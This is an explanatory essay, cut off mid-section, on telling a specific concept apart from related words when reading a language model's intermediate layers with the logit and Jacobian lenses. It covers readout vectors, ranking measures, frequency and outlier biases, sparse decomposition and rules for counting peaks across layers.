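# Telling one specific concept from its related words when reading a language model's intermediate layers

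## Reading intermediate layers as ranked words

A language model computes its next word in a series of steps called layers. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, can turn the model's internal state after any layer into a list of vocabulary words ranked by score. A method for doing this is called a lens. Researchers use lenses to look for concepts that appear in neither the text a model reads nor the text it writes.

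In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied out the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They then read the model's internal state partway through the word "crookedly". "Orange" ranked first over a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared among the top entries. The top words at intermediate layers also included "fruit", "thoughts", "imagine" and "focused". In the last few layers, the top entry switched to "edly", the piece of text that completes "crookedly".

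The peak for "orange" is ambiguous. The instruction did not name oranges. The model may have represented the orange specifically, as an example of a citrus fruit, or citrus fruit in general, for which "orange" happens to be the closest word in the vocabulary. The peak could also reflect the colour, since the sentence is about a painting. Any of these could put "orange" at the top of the list, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the list is produced.

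### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Language models handle text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Common words such as "orange" often have their own token, while rarer words are split into several. For Claude, the tokens in "crookedly" include "ook" and "edly". At every position in the text, the model outputs an estimated probability for each token in the vocabulary to come next.

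Between input and output, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token position. This vector is called the residual stream. In the largest version of GPT-2, it has 1,600 entries and passes through 48 layers in turn. Each layer reads the vector, computes an update and adds it to the vector. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from earlier positions, and another part processes the information at the position itself. The vector initially encodes little more than the identity of the current token, but by the last layer it contains what the model needs for its prediction.

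The model's final step uses a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model normalises (rescales) the final vector and takes its inner product with each row. An inner product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when the vectors point the same way. Each inner product is a token's score, or logit, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Lenses apply the same step to a vector from an intermediate layer.

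### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

The oldest of these methods simply skips the remaining layers. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, applied GPT-2's own output step to vectors from the middle of the network and named the method the logit lens. For a residual-stream vector h it computes

softmax(W_U norm(h)),

which amounts to asking what the model would predict if every later layer added nothing. The results were often sensible. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, later ones gave words of the right part of speech, and later ones still gave better guesses. For a passage that described a "model with 175" billion parameters, the early guess for the next word was "million".

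The method works as well as it does because layers add to the residual stream instead of replacing it, which tends to keep the same coordinates in use throughout the network. But nostalgebraist points out that a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and carry out the same computation, yet produce gibberish under the lens. The lens can also miss concepts in ordinary models. When a text repeated a phrase about plasma, GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" the second time, but the word ranked low until the last layers. The network had apparently kept a representation of the word somewhere and retrieved it late, so a low rank is weak evidence that a concept is missing.

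Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which measures how an intermediate layer's coordinates translate into the final layer's instead of assuming that the two layers share coordinates. Let h be the residual-stream vector at some layer and token position t. A very small change to h passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer vectors at position t and every later position t′. For small changes this relationship is linear, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. Each entry is the rate at which one coordinate of a final-layer vector changes with one coordinate of h.

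A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to put a concept into words with the particular use that this prompt makes of the concept. Gurnee and colleagues wanted only the general disposition, so they averaged the matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text that resembles a model's training data:

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t, over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t.

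This leaves one square matrix per layer, which researchers compute once and can then apply to any input. The readout is

softmax(W_U norm(J h)).

J converts the intermediate vector into final-layer coordinates, and the model's usual output step turns the result into a ranked list of words. If J is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, the formula becomes the logit lens again. For Sonnet 4.5, the default version takes derivatives of the next-to-last layer because the last one sometimes adds noise to the lists, and in tests on known intermediate concepts, averaging over as few as ten prompts was enough to beat the logit lens. The average is still a linear approximation of nonlinear layers. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) relates the matrix to the best possible linear readout and calculates how much nonlinearity makes the two differ.

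Because the average includes later positions, a word at the top of a J-lens list is one that the vector makes the model more likely to say at some point, across many contexts, but not necessarily next. This is how "orange" could lead the list while the model was writing "crookedly". *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares the two lenses on a 34-layer version of Gemma, Google's open model, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Under the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" followed at layer 29. Under the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and led the list from layer 22 to layer 24, after which words such as "legs" and "claws" ranked higher.

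The tuned lens also has a separate map for each layer, but researchers train that map to match the model's final output, so it tends to show the final answer early. On a question where the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then the answer "red", Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the network's depth onward.

### Readout vectors

The J-lens links every vocabulary token to a direction in the residual stream, called the token's readout vector. At a given layer, the readout vector for "orange" is the row of the matrix W_U J that corresponds to that token. This vector largely determines the token's rank in the list.

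*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) sets out why, for models with a common type of normalisation. The normalisation divides the vector by a positive number that is the same for all tokens, and it multiplies each coordinate by a fixed factor that one can fold into the readout vectors. Softmax then changes the scores into probabilities without changing their order. If d(w) is the readout vector of token w with the fixed factors included, the order of the list is the order of the inner products ⟨d(w), h⟩. "Orange" therefore stands above "lemon" exactly when

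⟨d(orange) − d(lemon), h⟩ > 0.

A token's rank depends on how its readout vector differs from the vectors of all the other tokens. A token will score high on almost any text if its readout vector points along a direction that most residual-stream vectors share. Readout vectors can also overlap, as *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) notes, so whatever raises one token's score may also raise the scores of related tokens.

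### Score, probability and rank

Researchers can report the same readout as a score, a probability or a rank. A token's score is its inner product with the residual-stream vector, before softmax. Researchers can check the score of one chosen token without sorting the whole vocabulary, as Gurnee and colleagues do when they test whether a concept exceeds some threshold. But a score doesn't show how other tokens did, and scores from different layers may not be on the same scale. A token's probability depends on every token's score, so it can fall because another token's score rose. Rank keeps only the order of the tokens, which makes it easy to follow across layers but discards the distance between one token and the next.

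The following numbers are invented, for a vocabulary of only five tokens, and show how far the three can diverge.

| Token | Rank at both layers | Score, layer A | Probability, layer A | Score, layer B | Probability, layer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| orange | 1 | 8.0 | 66% | 8.0 | 37% |
| lemon | 2 | 7.0 | 24% | 7.9 | 33% |
| fruit | 3 | 6.0 | 9% | 7.8 | 30% |
| wall | 4 | 2.0 | under 1% | 2.0 | under 1% |
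| edly | 5 | 1.0 | under 1% | 1.0 | under 1% |

The rank and score of "orange" are the same at both layers, but its lead over "lemon" shrinks from 1.0 to 0.1, and at layer B the three fruit words have almost the same score. A researcher who tracks only the rank or only the score of "orange" would miss this change. Its probability falls because the other fruit words' scores have risen, but this is easy to misread as a drop in the score of "orange" itself.

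Ranks can also obscure how much scores differ. In the middle of a real vocabulary's ranking, many thousands of tokens may have similar scores, so a slight change in score can move a word past many others. Near the top, adjacent words may have very different scores or almost identical ones. Looking only at the top word discards even more information, and nostalgebraist called it "a reductive window", since the model's eventual answer may be among the top three or ten words well before it ranks first.

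*Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), which studies how attention brings hidden information into a form that a lens can read, uses several measures. The main one is the target's percentile rank, which can be compared across models with vocabularies of different sizes. The paper also records the logarithm of the rank, which is more sensitive near the top of the list, and the target's lead in log-probability over control words of similar frequency. Only this last measure would show directly that the lead of "orange" over chosen comparison words had collapsed in the table above.

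Ranks still require a cut-off for deciding whether a concept is present. In their trials on holding a concept in mind, Gurnee and colleagues counted a concept as present if it ranked first at any layer and position. Other experiments in the same work use the top 3, top 10 or top 25, so the same list could meet one cut-off but not another.

### How the readout changes with depth

A peak also means different things at different depths. Gurnee and colleagues number layers by percentage depth, from 0 to 100, and find a similar progression in most of their readouts. Up to about layer 38, the lists are noisy and largely uninterpretable. Between about layers 38 and 92, they contain coherent and often abstract words, many of which appear in neither the prompt nor the output. In the last layers, the lists become predictions of the next token, as when "orange" gave way to "edly".

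Several statistics support this division. The top J-lens words almost never match the model's next token in the early layers. They match it somewhat more often in the middle band, and the match rate jumps in the last few layers. The scores also become more uneven at around layer 38, with a few tokens scoring far higher than the rest. In the middle band, the top word tends to stay the same from one token position to the next, as we would expect if it reflected a topic or task rather than a reaction to each new word.

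All of these statistics come from the J-lens itself, so they leave the early boundary uncertain. Noise in the first third of the network could mean that those layers hold no concepts of this kind or that the lens fails to read them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran a check that does not use the lens. They blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions, placed the blend in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", and measured how close the internal state came to that of either country alone. In early layers, the state changed smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From around layer 38, it stayed close to the state for one country or the other and switched sharply between them. This is good evidence that something in the model changes at that depth, but earlier layers may still contain concepts that a better lens could find.

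The boundaries are also approximate. The transition is more gradual in some models, and Gurnee and colleagues describe their choice of the late boundary as somewhat post hoc. Researchers can avoid basing such choices on the results by fixing the layer beforehand. *U-Space* (2026), which studies uncertainty in language models, reads every model at two-thirds of its depth, such as layer 40 of 60.

In the citrus case, the interesting peaks for "orange" are those between the early and late layers. A brief peak at layer 15 would probably be noise, and a peak at layer 97 would probably mean that the model was about to write the word.

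### Three claims that a peak may support

Even a clear peak in the middle band can be evidence for three different claims: that the model's internal state contains some content related to citrus fruit, that it contains the concept of an orange in particular, and that the model uses this concept in working out what to do.

The evidence for related content is fairly strong. When Gurnee and colleagues ran many trials of this kind without the instruction to think of something, the target concept almost never appeared in the readout, so the copied text alone does not explain the result. This does not show that the model was concentrating as instructed, because mentioning a concept in the prompt raised that rate almost as much as explicitly asking the model to focus on it.

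The claim about oranges in particular is harder to support, because other words rose as well. In one task from the same experiments, the model silently counts the characters in a line of text. For a line of 40 characters, the readout showed "forty", but also "39", "41", "43", "fifty" and "thirty". In another experiment, the list already contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean" when the model had read only "shark". After several animal names, the list filled up with animals, including some the model had not yet read. Gurnee and colleagues take this to mean that the model represents the shared category using the readout vectors of its members. If that is right, "orange" may lead the list as one of several words that together stand for citrus fruit.

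The J-lens can name only concepts that have a single token, so other concepts can appear only as fragments or related words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) gives the example of "photoperiodism", the response of living things to the length of the day. If the readout contains only the token "photo", a reader can't tell from the list whether it stands for photoperiodism or another word that begins with "photo".

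A concept that researchers can decode from a vector may be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may never use it, as Barez and colleagues explain in their discussion of classifiers trained on internal states. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this possibility to a scoreboard that tracks a game without affecting it. The J-lens does take causal effects into account, but it averages them over a thousand other prompts, so it can't establish whether the model used the concept on the prompt being studied. To find out, researchers have to change the concept inside the model and see whether the output changes too.

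Most of the difficulty in reading these lists is in telling whether a layer represents one specific concept or only related content. Experiments that test whether the model uses the concept don't remove this difficulty. If the readout vectors for "orange" and "lemon" overlap, intervening on one also changes part of the other, so a change in the output could come from what they share.

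## Why related words rise together

Readout vectors can overlap, so when the model represents something along a direction that several words share, all of their scores rise. A family of related words can therefore move up the list together when the model represents only what they have in common.

### A worked example

Suppose that at some layer, the readout vector for each country name combines a direction g that all countries share with a direction e that is specific to that country.

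d(France) = 0.8 g + 0.6 e(France)

d(Spain) = 0.8 g + 0.6 e(Spain)

These directions all have length one and are at right angles to each other. Each readout vector also has length one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and the vectors for any two different countries have an inner product of 0.8² = 0.64. A country's vector has an inner product of 0 with the vector for any word unrelated to countries.

Now compare two internal states. The state 10 g contains only the general idea of a country. The state 10 d(France) contains France.

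| State | France | Every other country | Unrelated words | France's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 g | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 d(France) | 10 | 6.4 | 0 | 3.6 |

In a vocabulary of 50,000 words with 100 country names, "France" would move from a low rank into the top 100 in both cases, so someone who followed only its rank might draw the same conclusion each time. In the general state, all the countries are tied, so a tiny disturbance would decide which one comes first.

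The margin, France's score minus another country's score, separates the two cases. For any state h,

⟨d(France) − d(Spain), h⟩ = 0.6 ⟨e(France) − e(Spain), h⟩.

The shared direction cancels, so the margin depends only on what distinguishes France from Spain. This requires the two vectors to contain exactly the same amount of g. If France's vector were 5% longer, the general state would score France at 8.4 and every other country at 8.0, so France would rank first even though the state contains nothing specific to France. Doubling the general content to 20 g would double this false margin from 0.4 to 0.8, and at 90 g it would reach 3.6, the same as the real margin in the table.

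France would have the same advantage if its vector were the same length as the others but contained more of the shared direction, as the vector for a typical member of a category might. A positive margin is therefore weak evidence until we know the word's margin when only the general content is present. A readout vector is the same for every input, so comparing inputs that carry the concept with inputs that lack it can cancel the advantage.

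### Overlap in real models

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) gives direct evidence that words with overlapping J-lens vectors rise together. In each of 19 language models, ranging from 410 million to 14 billion parameters, the researchers added one word's J-lens vector to the residual stream about halfway through the network and measured how the output probabilities of other words changed. They corrected for words that rise whichever vector is added, and for vectors that shift every word. After these corrections, words whose vectors overlapped more with the added vector tended to rise more, with an average rank correlation of 0.70. When the researchers shuffled the words, the correlation fell to between 0.01 and 0.04.

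The word whose vector was added usually still rose the most. In 18 of the 19 models, it ranked first among 1,500 candidates for at least 92% of the words tested. This resembles the second row of the table, where France scores 10 and its neighbours 6.4. We can't tell from the experiment how often a model's ordinary states resemble the first row.

Some related words seem to rise together in the readout. In the experiment where a list of animals filled the readout with animal words, Gurnee and colleagues also counted how many of a list's 80 words reached the top 25 at any layer in the middle band. When the words were unrelated, about six of the words read so far were present at any point, however long the list grew. When the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 were present within the first few items, though the model had not yet read most of them. After eight animals, a single colour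 word filled the readout with colours and pushed most of the animals out. The appearance of a particular animal in such a readout is therefore weak evidence that the model is representing that animal specifically.

Most pairs of words overlap much less than the invented countries. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* reports a test with 500 words. The researchers derived a representation for each word, which matched the word's own J-lens vector in at least 98% of cases. The average cosine similarity (the inner product after scaling both vectors to length one) with the J-lens vectors of the other 499 words was between about −0.01 and 0.01. This average is weak evidence about close relatives such as "France" and "Spain". The procedure also subtracts a background common to all words, which would hide any direction that the whole vocabulary shares.

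A word can also rise for reasons that have little to do with the meaning under study, because a token has one readout vector for all of its senses. "Orange", for example, has the same vector for the fruit and the colour. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) compared neuron activity for 407 ambiguous words in nine models. The same word used in two different senses produced more similar activity than two different words with the same meaning. In Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for the synonyms. Synonyms still overlapped more than unrelated words did. In GPT-2, the relative contribution of word form fell with depth from 0.74 to 0.29, on a scale where 1 means that form accounts for all of the overlap. These measurements come from neurons at positions where the word appears in the text, so they are only indirect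 evidence about lens readouts, but they make it risky to assume that a rise in "orange" always reflects the same concept.

### Vector length and word frequency

The 5% advantage in the example came from a longer vector. A word with a long readout vector has scores that rise and fall more as the state changes. The top of the list shows only the rises, so words with long vectors appear there more often than their meaning justifies.

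The evidence is mixed on whether common words have the longest vectors. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) shows that early in the training of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, the length of output vectors increased with a token's frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences, then declined for the most common tokens. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that tokens a model is less likely to generate tend to have longer unembedding vectors. Frequency is therefore a poor substitute for measuring length. Both results concern rows of the unembedding matrix, which the Jacobian can lengthen or shorten when it turns them into readout vectors at an earlier layer.

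Dividing each unembedding row by its length can remove some of this effect. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* does this when it ranks single words against phrases, but the standard J-lens ranking keeps the original lengths. If France's extra 5% came from the unembedding matrix, the division would restore the tie at 8.0. It would not help if the Jacobian had stretched France's vector more than the others.

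Word frequency can also affect readouts without any difference in vector length. In some models, including GPT-2, the final normalisation adds a fixed vector b after rescaling the state. This gives each word a bonus, the inner product of b with its unembedding vector, that doesn't depend on the state. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found that this bonus correlates well with how common a word is. In BERT-base, an older model that fills in missing words, the states were almost at right angles to b before the model added it, with an average absolute cosine of 0.08, so the preference for common words came from the output step. Any lens that uses the output step adds that preference to its readouts from earlier layers.

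Newer models often omit such a bias or give it little weight, according to *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026), which locates a preference for common words in a direction within the unembedding vectors themselves. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) found that the output vectors encode a word's average output probability along a shared direction. This direction works like g in the country example, but for common words in general. If a state has a component along it, common words rise together. The size of the rise can differ between states, and subtracting a constant for each word would not correct for that variation.

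One remedy is to remove the strongest shared directions before ranking. *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) uses a lens of this kind to label the directions in which individual neurons write. It removes the leading one, four or eight directions of the unembedding matrix and compares the results with the uncorrected lens. Removing these directions can suppress a preference shared by much of the vocabulary, but it would probably leave the "country" direction in place, since only a small group of words shares it.

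### Outlier dimensions and hub words

A few coordinates of the residual stream can take values far larger than the rest. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one coordinate is close to 500 in almost every state. A word whose readout vector has an entry of 0.02 at that coordinate gains about 10 points on almost every text, as much as France's total score in the table. Such a word will rank near the top of many lists, but its high rank carries no information about the texts.

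An informal replication of the J-lens on the smallest version of GPT-2 showed both this problem and the preference for common words. It measured how highly each lens ranked the word the model would output next, on 60 prompts, and the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. The bonus from the final bias had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of word frequency. Subtracting the bonus worsened the median rank of the model's next word at the first layer from 43 to 910 under the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 under the J-lens. The logit lens still did better, but much of the apparent quality of both readouts had come from the bonus.

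In a further test that kept only the largest 1% of the Jacobian's entries, the J-lens now won at 7 of the 11 layers, but its readout was nearly the same for every prompt. Only nine different words ranked first across the 60 prompts, and all were fillers such as commas and spaces. The readout still scored well on the rank metric because common words are often the right answer. The remaining entries came from two coordinates already known for their extreme values in GPT-2.

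This replication departed from the published method in several ways. It averaged over 30 text sequences, and later 150, instead of 1,000 prompts. That may matter little, since ten prompts were enough on Claude. The treatment of early token positions mattered more: leaving out the first 32 positions cut the average of the J-lens's median ranks in early layers from 8,320 to 408. The main test also measured only how well the J-lens predicted the immediate next word, while the J-lens is meant to pick up words that the model may say later. However, the J-lens also lost in a second test that looked up to five positions ahead. These results are a reasonable warning against using the J-lens on small GPT-2 models, but they are much weaker evidence about the large models for which Gurnee and colleagues reported success. The lesson about common words applies to any rank-based test in which common words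 are often the correct answer.

Hub words are a related hazard. In a space with many dimensions, a few points can be among the nearest neighbours of a very large number of others. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) found two kinds of hub in language models. Comparing states with unembedding vectors, as the model does to predict a word, gave hubs that were common words, reasonable to predict often, and varied with the context. The hubs found by comparing vocabulary vectors with one another, which the model never does, appeared to be a nuisance with no such justification. A J-lens readout at an intermediate layer falls somewhere between these cases, so a word that keeps appearing there could be one the model is often disposed to output, or just one whose vector lies close to many states. Reading the lens on varied, unrelated texts would at least identify these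 words.

### Regression and derivatives

Lenses also differ in which related words they show. The tuned lens and similar methods fit their maps to examples, while the Jacobian lens averages derivatives. The usual argument for derivatives is that a fitted map learns what tends to follow from a concept. If later layers usually retrieve "Paris" whenever the state contains France, a map trained to predict the final state will show "Paris" before the model has retrieved it. A derivative measures the effect of a change too small to trigger the retrieval, so it should show only "France".

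Suppose, for example, that x is the amount of France in the state, and that later layers add "Paris" at strength 10 if x exceeds 5 and add nothing otherwise. Suppose also that x is either 0 or 10, equally often. A regression line through these cases has a slope of 1, so the fitted lens shows as much "Paris" as there is France. But a tiny change in x has no effect on "Paris" at either value, so the average derivative is 0 and the Jacobian lens leaves "Paris" out.

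Correlation between concepts is not enough to produce this difference. If the later layers were linear, regression on the whole state would give the same matrix as the derivatives, however often France and Paris occurred together. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* gives a second case where the two methods agree. When the states follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the average Jacobian equals the least-squares regression slope, even for nonlinear layers. In the invented example, if x were normally distributed with mean 5 and standard deviation 5, and the jump at 5 were very steep but smooth, both methods would give a slope of about 0.8. Many states would then lie close to the threshold, where a small change triggers the retrieval.

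The argument for derivatives therefore depends on later layers behaving nonlinearly and on states being far from normally distributed. Both conditions are plausible. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object to explaining the lens through the normal case because real states have heavy tails and a few extreme coordinates. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* reports that in Qwen3-8B the errors from nonlinearity and non-normality both shrink towards the final layer, so the choice between regression and derivatives should matter most in earlier layers. This fits the earlier finding that the tuned lens showed "red" well before the J-lens did, although the tuned lens is trained on output probabilities and is not an ordinary regression.

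Even where the argument holds, it rules out only words that later layers would add. If the state already contains the general idea of a country, the Jacobian lens will raise "Spain" along with "France", because their readout vectors overlap at that layer.

### What the Jacobian lens favours

Ostrow and colleagues ask which directions survive the averaging. Averaging can cancel effects as well as summarise them, so the averaged matrix need not resemble the Jacobian of any single prompt. For a direction v of length one, they write the size of the lens's response as a product:

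‖J v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v).

The first factor, a, is the average size of the change in the final layer after a small push along v. The other two lie between 0 and 1. Lag coherence, ρ_τ, is high if the push has the same effect at each later token position, and low if the effects at different positions cancel. Context coherence, ρ_c, is high if the effect is the same across prompts. A push that raises a word in half of all prompts and lowers it equally in the other half would have a large a but a ρ_c near 0, and the lens would miss it. The formula does not include how much the states vary along v, so a direction the lens picks out can account for any share of their variation.

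The same theory shows how these preferences reach individual words. Any matrix can be broken into separate channels, each with an input direction v_i, an output direction u_i and a strength σ_i. If w is a word's unembedding vector, its readout vector is

d = Σ σ_i ⟨u_i, w⟩ v_i.

If two words both align with a strong channel, their readout vectors will overlap more than their unembedding vectors do. As an invented example, suppose two countries' unembedding vectors each have a component of 0.6 along a shared direction and 0.8 along a direction of their own, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.36. If the Jacobian doubles the shared direction and leaves the others unchanged, the similarity rises to 1.44/2.08, or about 0.69.

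The J-lens may amplify categories in particular. Ostrow and colleagues give a document's overall topic as an example of content that stays steady across positions, and each word's type as an example of content that changes quickly. In a passage about geography, the idea of a country would probably persist more steadily than any one country. If so, the J-lens would strengthen what the vectors for France and Spain share relative to what distinguishes them. This is an inference from the theory, and nobody appears to have tested it on related words.

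The researchers tested the theory on small artificial tasks in which a model had to track several hidden variables. They varied how long each variable persisted, how fast it rotated through its values and how much its effect depended on context, then trained two-layer transformers on the resulting sequences. The J-lens generally ordered the variables as the theory predicted. When the researchers varied rotation speed, for example, the order was right in every training run at the first layer and in all but one at the second. These are good tests of the mathematics, but the models had only two layers and a 128-entry residual stream, so the results provide little evidence about how a large model arranges countries.

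Gurnee and colleagues measured how many dimensions they needed to capture most of the variation among Claude's J-lens vectors. In early layers, the vectors were crowded into a few dimensions, and at around layer 38 they spread out sharply. Tens of thousands of vectors in so few dimensions must overlap considerably, so when related words rise together before that layer, the rise is particularly hard to interpret.

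### Breaking a state into a few words

Ranking scores each word separately, so it counts the same shared content once for every word that contains it. Sparse decomposition instead asks which small set of words could together account for the state:

h ≈ c₁ d(w₁) + c₂ d(w₂) + … + c_k d(w_k), with every c ≥ 0.

Gurnee and colleagues usually allow at most 25 words and find them with gradient pursuit. Gradient pursuit first chooses the readout vector that best matches the state. It then adjusts the weights, subtracts what the chosen vectors explain, finds the vector that best matches the remainder, and repeats.

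For the state 10 d(France), the method selects France with a weight of 10, which leaves no remainder. Its advantage is that it leaves out the other countries, which all scored 6.4 in the ranking. Gurnee and colleagues describe its word lists as typically less redundant than a ranking.

For the general state 10 g, the method has to start with one of the tied countries. If it chooses France, it assigns a weight of 8, which leaves 3.6 g − 4.8 e(France). Every other country now scores 2.88 against this remainder. After the method adds a second country and refits, both have a weight of about 4.9. With 25 countries, each has a weight of about 0.5. In this tidy example, many small, equal weights indicate a category, and one large weight indicates a member. A researcher who stopped after one word would see only France with a weight of 8. If France's vector were slightly longer and the method compared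 raw scores, it would choose France every time.

The method can also go wrong when the right concept has no readout vector. Suppose the state represents Burkina Faso in the same way that 10 d(France) represents France, but the name has no single token. Every country in the vocabulary scores 6.4, and the decomposition begins with one of them. A large unexplained remainder would reveal the mistake in this example, but large remainders are normal in a real model. In Claude, the selected J-lens vectors never explained more than 10% of the variation in the states beyond what random directions would.

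The vocabulary contains far more readout vectors than the residual stream has dimensions, so many different sets of words can add up to the same state, and no single set is the correct one. The limit is 25 because, in the middle layers, adding J-lens vectors beyond about that number typically improved the fit no more than adding random directions. Gurnee and colleagues caution that this is a count of active vectors, not ideas.

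*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses both methods to describe the directions it studies, decomposing them with gradient pursuit and ranking every word by its inner product with them. If a word ranks highly but is missing from the decomposition, its score may come mostly from overlap with a word that gradient pursuit chose. But gradient pursuit can also leave out a word that belongs in the decomposition. When two words have nearly identical readout vectors, as "France" and "French" might, a slight difference in vector length can decide which one is picked first, and subtracting that word's contribution removes most of the evidence for the other.

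## Rules for peaks that last across layers

A ranking or sparse decomposition describes one cell, meaning one layer at one token position. A lens experiment produces thousands of these results, so researchers need a rule for combining them to decide whether a concept appeared. Under several of the rules in use, a concept can count as present even if its word reached the top of the list in only one cell.

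### Rules in use

The simplest rule is to pick one layer and check whether the word is among the top k there. Gurnee and colleagues did this when they gave J-lens readouts to an existing automated auditor, a language model that investigates another model's behaviour. The auditor received only the top 25 words at layer 71. When they compared lenses, they searched every layer instead. They wrote prompts that require a known intermediate concept, chose one token position in each, and counted the concept as recovered if it entered the top k at any layer. Pass@k is the share of concepts recovered.

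Searching more layers finds more words. The earlier count of about six unrelated list words came from searching the whole middle band, while layer 79 alone gave only one or two. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model can store different concepts in different layers. That may be right, but searching many layers also gives each word more chances to enter the top 25 by accident.

The evaluation of the R-lens, a variant of the J-lens, instead measured pass@10 separately at each layer and took the mean. Early J-lens readouts may be noisy because errors build up as derivatives pass back through the network, so the R-lens treats certain nonlinear factors, such as the divisor in each normalisation, as constants. It beat the J-lens on all but the smallest models tested, and its advantage grew with model size. A concept that stays in the top ten for more layers raises the mean. But a mean of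 0.5 could come from every concept appearing at half of the layers, or from half of the concepts appearing at every layer, so the mean doesn't show how long any one concept lasted.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* defines two further measures. One, short-horizon layers (SHL), counts how many consecutive layers, going back from the last, have the actual next token as the lens's top word. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the standard J-lens averaged 0.94 layers. Positions where the last readout is wrong count as zero, so the average reflects both how early the readout settles on the next token and how often it is right. SHL suits next-word prediction but not hidden concepts. In the citrus example, "orange" would score zero no matter how many layers it had led, because "edly" replaced it at the end.

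The other measure, the intermediate-concept recall rate (ICR), is a raw count despite its name. It counts the cells where any accepted word for the concept is in the top ten. For the standard J-lens, it averaged 18.71 cells over six tasks, from 4.70 on a task about implied concepts to 40.07 on a multilingual one. These two figures are not directly comparable, because longer prompts have more cells and a concept with more accepted words is more likely to be counted. Comparing lenses on the same prompts is safer. In one such comparison, building the J-lens from only the 20% of position pairs with the strongest derivatives raised the average to 22.14. Even then, the count doesn't distinguish a concept that appears in 18 layers at one position from one that appears in a single layer at 18 positions.

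Dividing by the number of cells gives a true rate. Gurnee and colleagues report that when Claude narrated its own stream of consciousness, "thinking" was in the top ten at 58% of cells in roughly the first third of the middle band, and "conscious" at 7%.

Two other papers average scores for groups of words across layers. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) counts how many of the top ten words at each layer belong to a list of 50 English and Chinese words for falsity and confusion, then averages over the response and over layers 16 to 28. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) averages the log-probability of several word groups over layers 24 to 58. That range is based on the depth of Claude's middle band, so it doesn't depend on the paper's own results. Averaging weakens a spike at a single layer but doesn't remove it. In the first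 paper's measure, if ten listed words appeared at one of the 13 layers and none at the others, the average would be 0.77, the same as if ten layers had one each.

### Chance hits

Suppose a vocabulary has 150,000 tokens and a study reads 25 layers at 200 positions, or 5,000 cells. If each cell's top ten were drawn at random, a particular word would be in it with probability 10/150,000, or 1 in 15,000. Across all the cells, that word would average 0.33 hits, and a list of 15 words for the same concept would average five. The chance of at least one hit is about 28% for the single word and over 99% for the list. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the J-lens to study whether models recognise danger, keeps the top 100 words at each layer rather than the top ten, which would raise the single word's average to 3.3 chance hits.

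The arithmetic gives only a rough idea of the scale of the problem, because real readouts are not random draws. Some words appear constantly and most almost never. Gurnee and colleagues also built a lens for words and phrases that have no single token, and a small set of words topped its lists for many transcripts where they seemed irrelevant. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured a similar problem in a method that describes internal states in sentences. Each model had its own target word, so the researchers could count how often a word appeared in descriptions of models with a different target. Most words rarely did, but "book" appeared in 40% of such descriptions for one base model. A hit on "book" is therefore much weaker evidence than a hit on a rarer word.

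The only reliable way to find a word's chance rate is to measure it on texts of similar length and style that lack the concept. The search has to cover the same layers and number of positions, because a rule that accepts a hit anywhere is easier to satisfy in a longer text.

A word can also rank first at one layer and lose that rank by the last. *Darkness Visible* (2026) applied the tuned lens to 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model. The correct next token ranked first at some layer in 47% of cases, but at the last layer in only 39%. About one in six of the correct tokens that ranked first at some layer therefore no longer did at the last, and a rule that searches all layers would count these as successes.

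### Requiring consecutive layers

The instructions for the automated auditor contain an informal remedy. They warn that "Single-layer noise happens" and advise the auditor to give more weight to ideas that appear at several layers or several nearby positions. A sustained-rank rule makes this advice exact. Let r_ℓ be a word's rank at layer ℓ, at one token position. The rule counts the concept as present if there is some starting layer s for which

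r_ℓ ≤ k for every layer ℓ from s to s + m − 1.

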